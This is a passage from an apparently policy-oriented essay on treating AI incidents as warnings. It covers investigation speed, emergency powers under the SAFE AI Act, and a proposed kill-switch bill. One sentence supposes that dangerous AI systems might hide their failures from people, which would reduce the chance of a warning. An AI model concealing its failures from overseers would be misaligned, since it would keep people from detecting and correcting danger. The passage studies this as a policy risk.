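Smaller failures may also serve as warnings of larger ones. Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as such a warning. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Suppose the chance of a serious but survivable incident is 30% each year, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 2%. The survivable incident would come first about 94% of the time. But if the most dangerous AI systems were good at hiding their failures, people might notice survivable incidents no more often than catastrophes occurred, and the chance of a warning would fall to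 about 50%.

A warning is useful only if people act on it soon enough. With the same invented figures, the chance of catastrophe would be about 13% during a seven-year inquiry and less than 0.2% during a four-week investigation like METR's.

Even a quick investigation may be too slow if the dangerous activity continues in the meantime. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators began work at once, but regulators grounded the fleet only after another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157 more. An AI inquiry would therefore need to work alongside someone who could suspend the activity under investigation. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately, though most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even a timely order to stop might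 fail if the developer had no technical means of carrying it out. Another bill, described in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.
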